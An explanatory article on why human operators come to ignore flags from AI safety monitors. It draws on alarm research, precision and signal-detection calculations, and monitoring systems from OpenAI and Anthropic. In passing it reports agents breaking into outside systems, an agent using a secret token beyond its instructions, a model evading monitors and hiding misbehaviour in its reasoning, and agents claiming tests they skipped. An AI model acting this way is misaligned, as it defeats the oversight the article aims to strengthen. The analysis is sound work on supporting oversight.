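# How people learn to discount an entire source of AI warnings

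## What it means to discount a source of warnings

An AI safety monitor is a system, often itself an AI model, that watches another system and flags possible problems. A human operator decides how to respond to each flag and learns from experience how often the monitor is right. If most flags turn out to be false alarms, the operator may start to dismiss all of them, including the correct ones. Researchers have studied the same problem for decades in hospitals, air traffic control and storm warnings.

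For example, an operator at a software company might oversee a group of coding agents, which are AI models that carry out programming tasks by running commands and editing files on their own. Over three weeks, a monitor that watches the agents raises forty flags. The operator opens each one, reads the agent's log, and finds that the agent was doing what someone had asked it to do, such as deleting old test data or reading a settings file that contains a password. The forty-first flag is about an agent that is copying customer records to an outside server, but the operator sees that it came from the same monitor and closes it without reading it.

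The operator never looked at the forty-first flag, so that decision rested only on the flag's source. Source discounting means giving a warning less weight because of where it comes from, whatever its content. It can be partial, as when an operator opens a flag an hour late or only skims it. It also isn't stupid, since after forty spurious flags in a row, the forty-first is probably spurious too. The problem is the harm that can result when that guess is wrong.

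### Other reasons why a real flag goes unanswered

People may fail to act on a flag for several reasons other than having discounted its source. These cases look the same from outside, but they need to be distinguished because they have different remedies.

Alert fatigue is a decline in how well people respond to alerts because there are so many, whether or not the alerts are true. An operator with three hundred flags to clear before lunch will skim them even if every one is real, so a more accurate monitor that still raises three hundred won't help much. Habituation is a more basic process in which a person reacts less and less to a repeated signal, as when someone who works beside a buzzer stops noticing it. People habituate to the sound or the red banner itself, so a new sound can revive the reaction for a while even though the monitor is no better than before.

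An operator may also read a flag, compare it with the agent's log and conclude that the flag is wrong. This is a reasoned rejection of a single flag, and a well-run team wants operators to respond to false flags this way. A cross-check means looking at other evidence before acting on a flag or dismissing it. The operator in the example made forty cross-checks and then stopped making them.

A rough test for source discounting is to imagine the same warning from a different sender. If an operator ignores a monitor's flag that an agent is copying customer records to an outside server, but would surely have looked had a colleague mentioned it, the operator is probably discounting the monitor. Fatigue can also play a part. A monitor that raises many false flags usually raises many flags overall, so it tires people as well as making them distrust it, and a count of ignored flags doesn't show how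 much each cause contributed.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

The remaining terms are easiest to learn from a table. Suppose a monitor watches 10,000 agent tasks and something is wrong in ten of them. The figures are invented and, as in the example, there are forty false flags for every real one.

| | Something is wrong | Nothing is wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor raises a flag | 8 (hits) | 320 (false alarms) | 328 |
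| Monitor stays silent | 2 (misses) | 9,670 (correct silences) | 9,672 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of monitored cases with a real problem, here 10 out of 10,000, or 0.1%. The hit rate is the share of real problems that the monitor flags, 8 out of 10, or 80%. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, 320 out of 9,990, or 3.2%.

The monitor looks respectable on those last two numbers, but the operator sees only its 328 flags, of which 8 are real, and not the 9,670 tasks that passed without a flag. The share of flags that are real, 2.4%, is the monitor's precision, which the alarm literature calls positive predictive value. It is low mainly because real problems are rare. Researchers who study storm and flood warnings often quote a "false alarm ratio" instead, the share of warnings that prove false. For this monitor that ratio would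 be 97.6%, while the false alarm rate is 3.2%. Anyone who reads a vendor's figure for false alarms should check which of the two it is.

Two more terms describe what the operator does. Compliance means taking the action a flag requires, so it concerns the top row of the table. Reliance means taking no action when the monitor raises no flag, so it concerns the row below. An operator can stop complying but keep relying on the monitor, closing every flag unread while still assuming that the agent is behaving well when there are no flags. All ten problems then get through, and the company would be no worse off without the monitor.

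### Breznitz and the cry-wolf effect

The cry-wolf effect is the tendency to respond to warnings more slowly or less often after false ones. The name comes from the fable of the shepherd boy whose neighbours stopped coming. *Cry Wolf* (1984), by the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz, was an early study of the psychology of false alarms and made the effect a research subject. Later work in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, still cites the book for the name and the idea. Source discounting is one explanation for this behaviour, and probably the main one where people can see for themselves how each warning turned out.

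In *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) set out to confirm that the effect exists and to measure it. They gave 138 undergraduates a demanding hand-eye coordination task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25, 50 or 75% were true. "Probability matching" is a tendency to answer alarms about as often as they are true. If people follow this pattern, their distrust grows in proportion to the share of false alarms, rather than all at once.

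A source's record may not be the only thing that determines whether people discount it, though. *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations* (Mackie, 2023), a short briefing note on public hazard warnings, draws on Breznitz to report that people who understand why a single false alarm happened usually respond just as readily to the next warning. When a hazard has a high false alarm ratio, however, people take fewer precautions over time. Mackie also distinguishes trust in the message from trust in its source, and says an agency can strengthen both by being open about its errors. The note concerns people who might hear a few warnings a year, whereas an operator who gets several flags a day has a much longer record to learn from and much less patience for explanations.

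### What an AI monitor asks of people today

OpenAI's customers faced this kind of decision in September 2026, when the company released its model GPT-6 Astra. That summer, some of OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that, with the release, the company extended a monitoring system modelled on its internal one to outside customers' use of Astra with tools. OpenAI regards the model's own good conduct as the main protection and the monitor as an extra layer that also shows the company how its models misbehave.

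OpenAI's developer documentation, *Misalignment monitoring*, describes a narrow job for the monitor, which is to check whether an agent is interpreting the user's instructions properly when the consequences are serious, namely when it accesses or transfers sensitive data or makes destructive changes. The monitor examines both the agent's reasoning and its actions, but it runs asynchronously, so the agent keeps working during the review. A deletion may therefore be complete before the monitor flags it, and stopping the conversation doesn't restore the files. A user who dismisses a flag may leave damage that has already happened undiscovered.

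What the user sees depends on the product. In ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the system may pause the conversation. According to OpenAI's help page *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?*, the user should then open "Review findings", read the explanation, and cross-check it against what they wanted and the agent's recent changes and tool calls. A user who is satisfied can let the agent continue, if the product allows it, and one who is unsure should leave the task stopped. The monitor stays on after the user resumes and can pause the same conversation again.

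Sometimes the conversation ends, which can happen on a phone or when OpenAI has agreed not to retain any of the customer's data. The user then gets no detailed explanation and can't resume the conversation. OpenAI recommends reviewing the work the agent has already done.

Monitoring is uneven for companies that build products on OpenAI's models through its API, or programming interface. In the newer Responses API, the system can block a conversation if the request preserves context in one of three ways that let the monitor recognise a continuation. The customer's program then receives an error, and there is no general way to resume. If the request uses none of these methods, the system still monitors it and can send an alert, but won't stop the conversation automatically. This monitoring does not cover the older Chat Completions API. That is hard to reconcile with the safety overview, which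 describes monitoring "all tool-using inference" in the external deployment. The more specific documentation is the better guide for customers deciding what to rely on.

Administrators can also have alerts sent to their own server. Each alert contains little more than an identification number, which the customer's software uses to retrieve a record that points to the request concerned. The record may name a category of concern, or its reason field may be empty. OpenAI warns that even a marker showing it registered a block does not confirm that the agent stopped. When an alert gives no reason, the recipient can judge it only by the monitor's reputation, unless they search the company's own logs. This seems especially likely to lead people to discount the source, which is one argument for including explanations in flags.

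#### A flag calls for review

OpenAI says a flag means that someone should review the agent's actions, but it "does not establish" that the user broke a policy or that the agent went against its instructions. OpenAI also tells developers that the monitor can miss problems and flag legitimate work, and that they should keep other safeguards, including human approval of consequential actions. Two days before the release, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) told users to expect the system to occasionally slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

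Some of these false flags are probably unavoidable, because the monitor has to compare what the agent did with what the user wanted, and only the user fully knows what they wanted. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, gives an example from a simulation. A user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice. Astra took a secret access token from a running service's settings and used it to read Slack messages as that service. Nothing in the conversation explicitly permitted this, and the monitor gave the case its second-highest rating. Many engineers would be appalled by what Astra did, but a few would consider the flag another false alarm.

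The system card also reports how common flags are. OpenAI reran 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff's past work with Astra in a simulated setting, and the monitor rated each result for severity from 0 to 4. It gave 34 of them a 3 or higher and roughly 7,400 (13.62%) a 1 or 2, which is more than two hundred minor flags for each serious one. A minor flag can still be correct, since the low ratings cover things like an agent overstating its success. OpenAI used the ratings to compare models, and the figures don't show how often a customer's work gets interrupted. Still, an operator who received all of these flags in a single stream would soon start closing them the way the operator in the example did.

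The most awkward case is severity 4, the top level, which applies when the monitor judges an action to be part of a broader misaligned plan. These are the warnings that people who worry about AI most want to hear. OpenAI reports that, outside artificial tests of the monitor, every severity 4 flag so far has been a false positive. A responder who relied only on this record would ignore the next flag, and the record could improve only after a real case had occurred.

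The absence of warnings also calls for some doubt. The same card reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to reveal misbehaviour in its written reasoning, and that it can sometimes evade the monitors when testers instruct it to. So an operator who has stopped reading flags can't safely take a quiet day as a sign that nothing went wrong.

#### Who has to prove what

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes an internal rule that puts the burden of proof on staff who want to dismiss the most serious flags. When the monitor finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They are to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the flag is false. Staff don't need to believe the monitor for this to work, since they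 can't dismiss a flag just because the monitor is usually wrong and need evidence about the specific case.

Automated checks also reduce the number of flags that reach a person. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four layers that come before the human response: probes that read the model's internal activity, a reviewing model, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation. In August OpenAI estimated that this monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

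Outside customers have to write their own rule. The documentation advises them to stop the affected work, keep the records, show the error to whoever is responsible for the task and never retry automatically. The advice against retrying matters because a developer who tires of interruptions can write a few lines of code that catch the error and restart the task. From then on, the product discounts every flag the monitor raises, with no operator involved.

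A stricter threshold would reduce the number of false flags, but it would also miss more real problems, which few designers will accept when the faults are rare and serious. Most flags from monitors for such faults will therefore probably still be false. Anyone who deploys one needs a way to get people to keep opening its flags after a long run of false ones.

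## Working out what a flag from a monitor is worth

A company can work out what share of its monitor's flags will be real if it knows the base rate, the hit rate and the false alarm rate. Suppose it runs 100,000 agent sessions a week, where a session is one continuous piece of work by one agent, and the agent does something seriously wrong in 20 of them. The base rate is then 0.02%. If the monitor's hit rate is 90%, it flags 18 of the 20 bad sessions. If its false alarm rate is 1%, it also flags about 1,000 of the 99,980 harmless sessions. The operators therefore get about 1,018 flags a week, of which 18 are real, so the precision is 1.8%.

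### From error rates to precision

This calculation is an application of Bayes' rule, the formula in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of new evidence. For flags, the formula is:

precision = (hit rate × base rate) / (hit rate × base rate + false alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

The fraction is the share of all sessions that are both bad and flagged, divided by the share that are flagged for any reason.

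The rule is easier to use with odds. Before any flag, the odds that a session is bad are 20 to 99,980, or about 1 to 5,000. The monitor is 90 times as likely to flag a bad session as a harmless one (90% against 1%), so a flag multiplies the odds by 90, to about 1 to 56. The operator has learned a lot from the flag, but the session is still almost certainly harmless.

The company gets very different results from a monitor with the same hit rate and fewer false alarms. The last column is based on an operator needing half an hour to check each flag.

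| False alarm rate | Real flags | False flags | Precision | Hours of checking a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18 | 1,000 | 1.8% | 509 |
| 0.1% | 18 | 100 | 15% | 59 |
| 0.01% | 18 | 10 | 64% | 14 |

A better hit rate would hardly help. A monitor that caught all 20 bad sessions with a false alarm rate of 1% would still have a precision of only 2.0%. About half the flags are real when the false alarm rate equals the base rate times the hit rate, which here means one false flag in about 5,500 harmless sessions.

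The base rate matters just as much, and it depends on what the company counts as wrong. If the company also counted lesser offences, such as an agent claiming to have run a test that it skipped, perhaps 2% of sessions would be bad. A monitor with a false alarm rate of 1% would then have a precision of about 65%, provided it caught the lesser offences equally well.

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, point out that operators can estimate a system's precision fairly well from experience, but not its hit rate or false alarm rate. They also note that silence becomes more trustworthy as problems get rarer. In the example, only 2 of the roughly 99,000 unflagged sessions are bad. An operator could be right both to doubt nearly every flag from this monitor and to feel reassured when it raises none.

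Precision depends on the base rate, so a precision figure from a laboratory test can badly mislead a buyer. Developers often test monitors on a balanced set, in which half the cases are bad, and the example's monitor would have a precision of 98.9% on such a set. *SITO* (2026), an evaluation of a commercial service that screens text for harmful content, therefore recalculates precision at assumed base rates of 1, 5 and 10%. It also uses the lowest hit rate and the highest false alarm rate that are plausible given the size of the test. That caution is sensible because even a test with no false alarms in 300 harmless sessions is compatible, by *SITO*'s statistical method, with a false alarm rate of 1.3%. To show that the rate is below 0.01%, a vendor would need about 38,000 harmless sessions with no false alarms.

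Some published scores can't be used to predict how many flags would be false in production. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, tested OpenAI's models as judges of misbehaviour in conversations, using a set with a higher proportion of bad cases than real traffic. The results are F1 scores, which combine precision and hit rate into one number. They are still good evidence that newer models judge better than older ones.

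### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory separates how good a monitor is from where its threshold is set. The monitor gives each session a suspicion score. Bad sessions tend to score higher than harmless ones, but the scores overlap, because an agent deleting old test data can look a lot like an agent deleting customer records. The designer picks a threshold, and the monitor flags every session that scores above it. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but more misses. The theory measures how good the monitor is by its sensitivity, the distance between the typical score of a bad session and that of a harmless one.

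In the simplest version, the scores of each group form a bell curve of the same width, and sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. For the monitor in the example, d′ is 1.28 − (−2.33), or about 3.6.

If the company raises the threshold until the false alarm rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, the sensitivity stays at 3.6 and the hit rate drops from 90% to about 70%. At a false alarm rate of 0.01%, the hit rate would be about 46%, and the monitor would miss 11 of the 20 bad sessions. So the three rows of the table above can't describe one monitor at three settings. To keep the hit rate at 90%, the company would need a monitor with a sensitivity of about 4.4 for a false alarm rate of 0.1%, and about 5.0 for 0.01%. These figures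 are only a guide, because real scores may not follow a bell curve so far out in the tails.

Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014), in *Operators' adaptation to imperfect automation*, say that designers tend to set thresholds very low, which produces more false flags. But a very high threshold can make a monitor nearly useless. *SkillGate* (2026) compares tools that look for malicious "skill files", which are instruction files that users add to coding agents. One tool wrongly flagged only 11 of 1,500 harmless files (0.73%), slightly fewer than the paper's own tool. But it did so by flagging almost nothing, and it missed 82% of the malicious files.

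More computation can improve a monitor's sensitivity. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that approves or blocks the actions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, so that users don't have to. A quick yes-or-no check, which Anthropic instructs to err towards blocking, wrongly flags 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower check then reasons about each flagged action. Together, the two checks wrongly flag 0.4% of harmless actions and miss 17% of dangerous ones. On the bell-curve model, the quick check alone would miss about 41% of dangerous actions if Anthropic raised its threshold enough to match that 0.4%. Adding the slower check seems to raise d′ from about 2.9 to 3.6.

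### Error rates of current AI monitors

Auto mode is thus about as sensitive as the monitor in the example, with a stricter threshold. With those error rates, the example company's monitor would have a precision of about 4%.

Anthropic had only 52 real dangerous actions to test on, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30%. The figures are also for single actions, and one session can contain many. With a 0.4% chance of a false alarm on each action, a session of 26 actions has about a 10% chance of at least one. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, include a block, and offered this as evidence that the system is useful. It may be, but at the earlier 0.4% rate, false alarms alone could produce that many blocks.

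OpenAI has a similar system for Codex, called Auto-review. Codex works freely inside a sandbox, a restricted area, and a separate agent reviews anything it tries to do outside it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, of which 720 needed review. The reviewer denied seven. They don't report how many denials were correct, but even if all of them were mistakes, false alarms would make up only about 1% of reviewed actions, or 0.07% of all actions. A buyer comparing false alarm rates therefore needs to know whether a vendor divided by reviewed actions or by all actions.

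A monitor's false alarm rate can also depend on the kind of work it checks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper on filters that block dangerous requests to a chatbot, reports that the filters wrongly flagged 1.5% of one set of chemistry questions and 26% of a harder set. So a chemistry company could find the filters unbearable even if other customers barely noticed them.

The next table applies these error rates to the example's base rate of 0.02%, as if each rate held for whole sessions. Where the table assumes a perfect hit rate, the precision is an upper limit.

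| Monitor | Source | False alarm rate | Hit rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, quick check only | Anthropic | 8.5% | 93.4% | 0.2% |
| Auto mode, both checks | Anthropic | 0.4% | 83% | 4% |
| Auto-review | Trębacz and colleagues | at most 1% | 90.3% (synthetic cases) | at least 1.8% |
| Strict skill-file scanner | *SkillGate* | 0.73% | 18% | 0.5% |
| Chatbot filters, easier chemistry | *Constitutional Classifiers* | 1.5% | 100% (assumed) | at most 1.3% |
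| Chatbot filters, harder chemistry | *Constitutional Classifiers* | 26% | 100% (assumed) | at most 0.08% |

Anthropic has also published a nearly direct measurement of precision. It used a model to regrade Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged. The model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 2.4% of the flagged sessions that ran in auto mode, and in 6.3% of those where users approved actions by hand. These figures are not far from the example's 1.8%, although they leave out milder problems that the pipeline may have been right to flag.

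Anthropic interprets the gap between 2.4% and 6.3% as a sign that auto mode prevents harm. If that is correct, auto mode also raises the share of later monitors' flags that are false, because a safeguard that stops problems early lowers the base rate for every monitor after it.

Base rates can be far lower than 0.02%. After some of its models broke into real outside systems during security tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those more closely and found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious, which is one incident for every 2.3 million flagged transcripts. At half an hour per transcript, the review would have taken people 4.6 million hours.

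Companies also save effort by monitoring only a sample of sessions. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blog's summary of that report, Anthropic's monitoring of its internal traffic passes about 50 cases a week to human reviewers after an automated stage filters out false positives. For some kinds of traffic, it samples only 0.2%. Sampling removes real and false flags in the same proportion, so precision stays the same, but a much smaller share of problems gets flagged. If the example company sampled 0.2% of its sessions, its monitor would catch one bad session about every 28 weeks.

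### When a flag is worth checking

A low precision does not by itself make a flag worthless. Let C be the cost of checking a flag and L the loss that the check averts if the flag is real. A check gains precision × L on average, so it is worth making when precision × L is greater than C, or:

precision > C / L

Suppose that checking a session takes half an hour of an operator's time, which costs $50, and that catching a bad session averts a loss of $100,000. Checking a flag is then worthwhile if the monitor's precision is above 0.05%. At a precision of 1.8%, about 98% of flags are false, but checking one still averts an expected loss of about $1,770, or 35 times the cost. Checking a random session would avert an expected loss of only $20, because the base rate is 0.02%, so without a monitor the company would be right not to check.

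OpenAI's developers use a fuller version of the rule for an AI reviewer that comments on proposed code changes. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, want each comment to maximise the chance that it is correct times the cost it saves, minus the cost of checking it, minus the chance that it is wrong times the damage from a false alarm. If F is that damage, the formula becomes:

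precision > (C + F) / (L + F)

If a false flag also costs the company $200 by interrupting legitimate work, the minimum precision rises from 0.05% to 0.25%, which is still well below the 1.8% precision of the flag.

Trębacz and colleagues nevertheless chose to let their reviewer miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because they expect people to bypass a noisy system. Programmers change their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. Ordinary bugs are common, so a code reviewer can reach that rate much more easily than a monitor for rare and serious misconduct. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that a correct comment about something trivial, like a typo in a private notebook, can have negative value because L is close to zero.

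L should include only the part of the loss that a check can still prevent. If an agent has already sent customer records to an outside server, an operator who opens the flag an hour later might save $10,000 out of the $100,000 by changing passwords and warning customers. The minimum precision is then 0.5%. The operator may also fail to recognise a real problem, which further reduces the average loss averted.

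Manzey and colleagues note that someone who followed the cost rule strictly would respond to every alarm from a given system or to none, depending on whether the system's precision was above or below the threshold. People often respond to only some of the alarms instead. An operator who can see that some flags concern customer data and others a scratch folder has good reason to treat them differently, because L differs between the two.

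### Who pays for the check and who bears the loss

Under the rule, the example company should check all 1,018 flags. That would take 509 hours a week, or nearly thirteen people working full time. It would cost about $51,000 and prevent $1.8 million in losses, so by this calculation the company should hire them. But it may have only one operator, who also has another job to do. Even if that operator spent a full 40-hour week on flags, they would check 80 and find one or two of the 18 real ones.

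The operator's costs and benefits differ from the company's. Suppose the operator values half an hour away from their other work at $50, and that missing a real problem would cost them personally about $2,000 in lost bonus and weekends spent cleaning up. By the same rule, they should check only flags with a precision above 2.5%, while the company's minimum is 0.05%. A flag with a precision of 1.8% falls between the two, so closing it unread is sensible for the operator but harms the company.

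No one here has misjudged the monitor, so telling the operator to be more vigilant or explaining Bayes' rule to them wouldn't change their answer. The company could change it by setting aside paid time for checks, so that they no longer take time from work the operator's manager cares about more. It could also make checks quicker. If a check took three minutes instead of thirty, the operator's minimum would fall to 0.25% and the whole week's flags would take 51 hours. In auto mode, a false alarm usually takes no human time, because the agent gets the refusal with a reason and looks for another way to do the task. A person gets involved only after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session.

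### How a record builds up and locks in

So far the operator has known the monitor's precision. In reality they have to estimate it from the flags they open, and a standard way to model this uses the beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible precision from 0 to 100% is. An operator with no prior opinion starts from a uniform prior, which makes every value equally plausible. After they have opened some flags, the average of the curve is:

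estimated precision = (real flags + 1) / (flags opened + 2)

The prior has the same effect as having already seen one real flag and one false one, so an operator who has opened 40 flags and found 2 real ones estimates a precision of 3/42, or about 7%.

Forty flags is not much evidence. The beta distribution for that record gives a 95% chance that the true precision is between about 1.5% and 16.5%, so the record could easily have come from the monitor whose precision is 1.8%. About half of the people who open 40 flags from that monitor will find no real ones, and their estimate will be 2.4%. Two operators using the same monitor could therefore honestly disagree about whether it has ever been right.

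Even professional reviewers often have only a short record to go on. For eleven months, Anthropic failed to apply some of its biological safety filters to traffic from contractors who provide human feedback. According to ai.rud.is, when the company later screened the transcripts it had kept, the screening flagged 62 that were not from its own adversarial tests, and the company found no evidence of concerning misuse in any of them. Under the beta model, someone who started with no opinion would now expect 1 in 64 such flags (1.6%) to be real. That would still justify reading the next one, because the risk involves biological weapons.

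A single estimate can also hide large differences between kinds of flag. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) applies the beta model to a classifier that sorts AI incident reports into risk categories. In hand checks, the classifier's precision ranged from 93% in the best categories to 13% in the worst. Suppose a monitor were equally uneven and raised 10 flags a week of its best kind and 190 of its worst. Its overall precision would be 17%, and an operator who kept one record for the whole monitor would assign a 17% chance of being right to flags that are right 93% of the time.

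The beta model so far assumes that the operator keeps opening flags. If the operator whose minimum is 2.5% finds that the first 39 flags are all false, their estimate falls to 1/41, or 2.4%, and they close every later flag unread. Because they never learn whether those later flags were real, their estimate stays at 2.4%.

This can happen even with a monitor that is worth the operator's time. If its true precision is 5%, twice the operator's minimum, about one operator in seven will find that the first 39 flags are all false and give up. Operators with better early luck keep checking and gradually correct their estimates. Overestimates of a monitor's precision are therefore more likely to be corrected than underestimates, because operators who give up no longer learn whether its flags are true.

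Improvements go unnoticed for the same reason. The company might replace the monitor with one that has a false alarm rate of 0.01%, so that 64% of flags are now real. The operator who stopped reading them still believes only 2.4% are. They might notice fewer flags, but that doesn't necessarily mean the monitor is more accurate. Even once they start checking again, it takes many real flags to outweigh a long bad record.

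The *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* handles missing evidence more carefully than a busy operator would. All 323 of its hand checks were of security incidents, so it had none for the group it calls AI harms. It therefore treats the precision for that group as unknown and keeps the uniform prior, which has an average of 50%.

An operator may instead count every flag they close as false, since nothing bad seemed to follow. Someone who found 2 real flags in 40, then closed the next 100 unread and counted them all as false, would lower their estimate of the share of flags that are real from 7% to 2%. If 7% was correct, about seven of those 100 flags were real. Unless someone traces the damage back to a closed flag, the operator will remember all seven as further evidence that the monitor is usually wrong.

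## Predicting how people respond to a source with a known record

An operator who has learned that only 1.8% of a monitor's flags are real still has to decide how to respond to the next one. Psychologists have studied this decision since the 1990s, usually by giving people an alarm of known precision and other work to do at the same time.

In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, Getty and colleagues (1995) measured how quickly people responded to warnings. According to Manzey and colleagues, most responses were immediate when at least 39% of the warnings were true, but people clearly shifted to responding slowly when only 25% were true, the lowest share in the study. Few monitors for rare misconduct will issue warnings that are true even 25% of the time.

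Bliss, Gilson and Deaton looked instead at how many alarms people answered, and found that most people showed probability matching, which means they answered alarms at about the rate that the alarms were true. Only about 10% answered every alarm when 75% were true or none when 25% were true.

That minority had the better strategy if the aim was to be right as often as possible. Suppose that 30% of alarms are true and that people can't tell which ones. Someone who ignores them all is right 70% of the time. Someone who answers a random 30% of them handles 30% of the true alarms and 70% of the false ones correctly:

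share of correct decisions = 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58%

When a monitor's precision is very low, matching is hardly better than ignoring every flag. An operator at the example company who opened a random 1.8% of the 1,018 weekly flags would read about 18 a week and find a real one about every three weeks.

### Alarms that people can't check

Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments with 256 students, covering a wider range of precision than earlier studies. Each student played an operator in a chemical plant. About six containers a minute passed an inspection point, and an automatic system showed a green or red light for each. The student could send the container back for rework or let it pass. At the same time, students earned points by doing sums to order chemicals.

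The alarm always had a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 40%. The researchers varied only the base rate of bad containers, from 5% to 81%, which produced precisions of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90%. Students first practised on 100 containers, with a buzzer after each wrong decision, and then saw a table of the alarm's true record.

In the first experiment, 56 students could not check whether an alarm was right. By the second round, they answered about 16% of alarms when 10% were right, and nearly all of them when 70% or 90% were right. When fewer alarms were right, the averages looked like probability matching, which means answering alarms as often as they are right, but few individuals did this. Of the 35 students whose alarms were right half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them, 16 answered some, and three answered almost all. Those who answered some tended to answer more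 than matching would predict, such as 20% of alarms when 10% were right and 66% when 50% were right.

A team's average response rate can therefore be a poor predictor of what any one operator will do. If a team reads 40% of its flags, one member may be reading nearly all of them and another almost none, and whether a flag about a real problem gets read then depends on who is on shift.

### What changes when people can check

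In the second experiment, 80 students could cross-check an alarm by opening a menu and looking at a heat image of the container, which always showed whether the alarm was right. This took about eight seconds, during which they couldn't order chemicals. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even at a precision of 10%, when nine in ten alarms were false, students checked most alarms, and no student ignored 90% or more.

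People made better decisions with less precise alarms. They handled 98% of alarms correctly when precision was 10%, but only 82% when it was 70%. At the higher precision, they more often acted without looking.

In the third experiment, 60 students had to inspect two readings to check an alarm, which took about 14 seconds. They checked slightly less often at every level of precision, but the pattern stayed the same. The fourth experiment gave another 60 students a third task, opening and closing valves in the right order to replace coolant. The twelve students in the 10% precision group now ignored most alarms, and three of them ignored more than 90%. The table shows the most common response in each experiment.

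| Precision | No check possible | 8-second check | 14-second check | Check available, extra task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Ignore | Check | Check | Ignore |
| 30% | Mixed | Check | Check | Check |
| 50% | Mixed | Check | Check | Check |
| 70% | Act | Check | Check | Act |
| 90% | Act | Act | Act | Act |

An earlier review by Bliss, which Manzey and colleagues summarise, supports the same conclusion. In Bliss's own studies, at most 12% of people answered all or none of the alarms when they could check them, compared with up to 52% when they couldn't.

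The students checked more than was worthwhile under the cost rule, precision > C / L. A correct decision about an alarm earned two points and a wrong one lost two, so L was four points. Each order of chemicals earned 1.5 points, and students with unreliable alarms in the first experiment completed about 75 orders in a 13-minute round, or about one every ten seconds. An eight-second check therefore took time worth roughly 1.2 points, so the minimum precision was about 30% for an eight-second check and about 50% for a 14-second one. At a precision of 10%, students in both experiments would have earned more by ignoring the alarms, but they kept checking.

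Manzey and colleagues offer two explanations. The students may have felt that missing a bad container was worse than reworking a good one, perhaps because the story was set in a chemical plant. Or people may generally find it easier to forgive themselves for wrongly obeying a warning than for wrongly ignoring one. Either tendency would help an AI monitor, because operators would open more flags than their own gains and losses justify.

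It may not help enough, though. The lowest precision in these experiments was more than five times that of the example company's monitor, and a check took seconds rather than half an hour. The check also showed whether the alarm was right, whereas an operator may read an agent's log and still not know whether the flag was right. An operator who has other work and needs half an hour for each check will probably behave more like the students who ignored most alarms. What evidence to include with a flag is therefore an important design choice.

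### Distrust or calculation

The cry-wolf effect could come from a loss of trust, as people often describe it, or from a calculation that checking isn't worth the time. Wiczorek and Manzey (2010), in *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, tried to separate these explanations, apparently using the 56 students from the first experiment. After the practice round, the students estimated how often the alarm had been right and marked on a 20-centimetre line how much they trusted its alarms.

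The students' estimates of precision were fairly accurate, though too high for the alarm with 10% precision and too low for those with 70% and 90%. The estimates also predicted behaviour better than trust did. Their correlation with the share of alarms that students answered was 0.65, compared with 0.35 for trust. Further analysis gave no sign that low estimates reduced responses by reducing trust.

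The trust ratings were also odd because they were lowest for the alarm that was right half the time. Students said they trusted it less than an alarm that was wrong nine times in ten. Wiczorek and Manzey suggest that the students were rating how predictable the alarm was, and it is easy to decide how to respond to an alarm that is nearly always false.

This is suggestive evidence for calculation, but trust was measured by a single mark on a line, which is crude enough that it can make trust look unimportant when it isn't. Wiczorek and Manzey also cite studies that did find a close link between trust and responses. I find the experiment with the extra task more convincing evidence that people weigh what they would give up by responding, because students with more to do ignored more of the alarm's warnings even though its record was the same as before.

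Calculation doesn't explain everything either, since students also checked alarms that weren't worth checking and answered random shares of alarms they would have done better to ignore. Most likely, people judge a source's record fairly well and then follow a rough rule that favours not missing anything. A survey question about how much operators trust a monitor may therefore predict little about their behaviour, while one about how many of its last twenty flags were real would probably predict more.

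### Whether false alarms make people doubt the silence

The psychologist Joachim Meyer introduced the distinction between compliance and reliance in papers from 2001 and 2004. Wickens and Colcombe (2007) explain in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* that, in his account, false alarms reduce compliance, which is people's willingness to act on an alarm, while misses reduce reliance, which is their willingness to depend on its silence.

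Manzey and colleagues' first experiment supports this. In the three groups where at least 86% of green lights were correct, all the students left green lights alone, even though 50 to 90% of the red lights were false. Misses had a stronger effect once students could check. When the share of correct green lights fell from 98% to 93%, the share of green lights that students checked rose from zero to about 40%. With the extra task, it rose only to about 9%.

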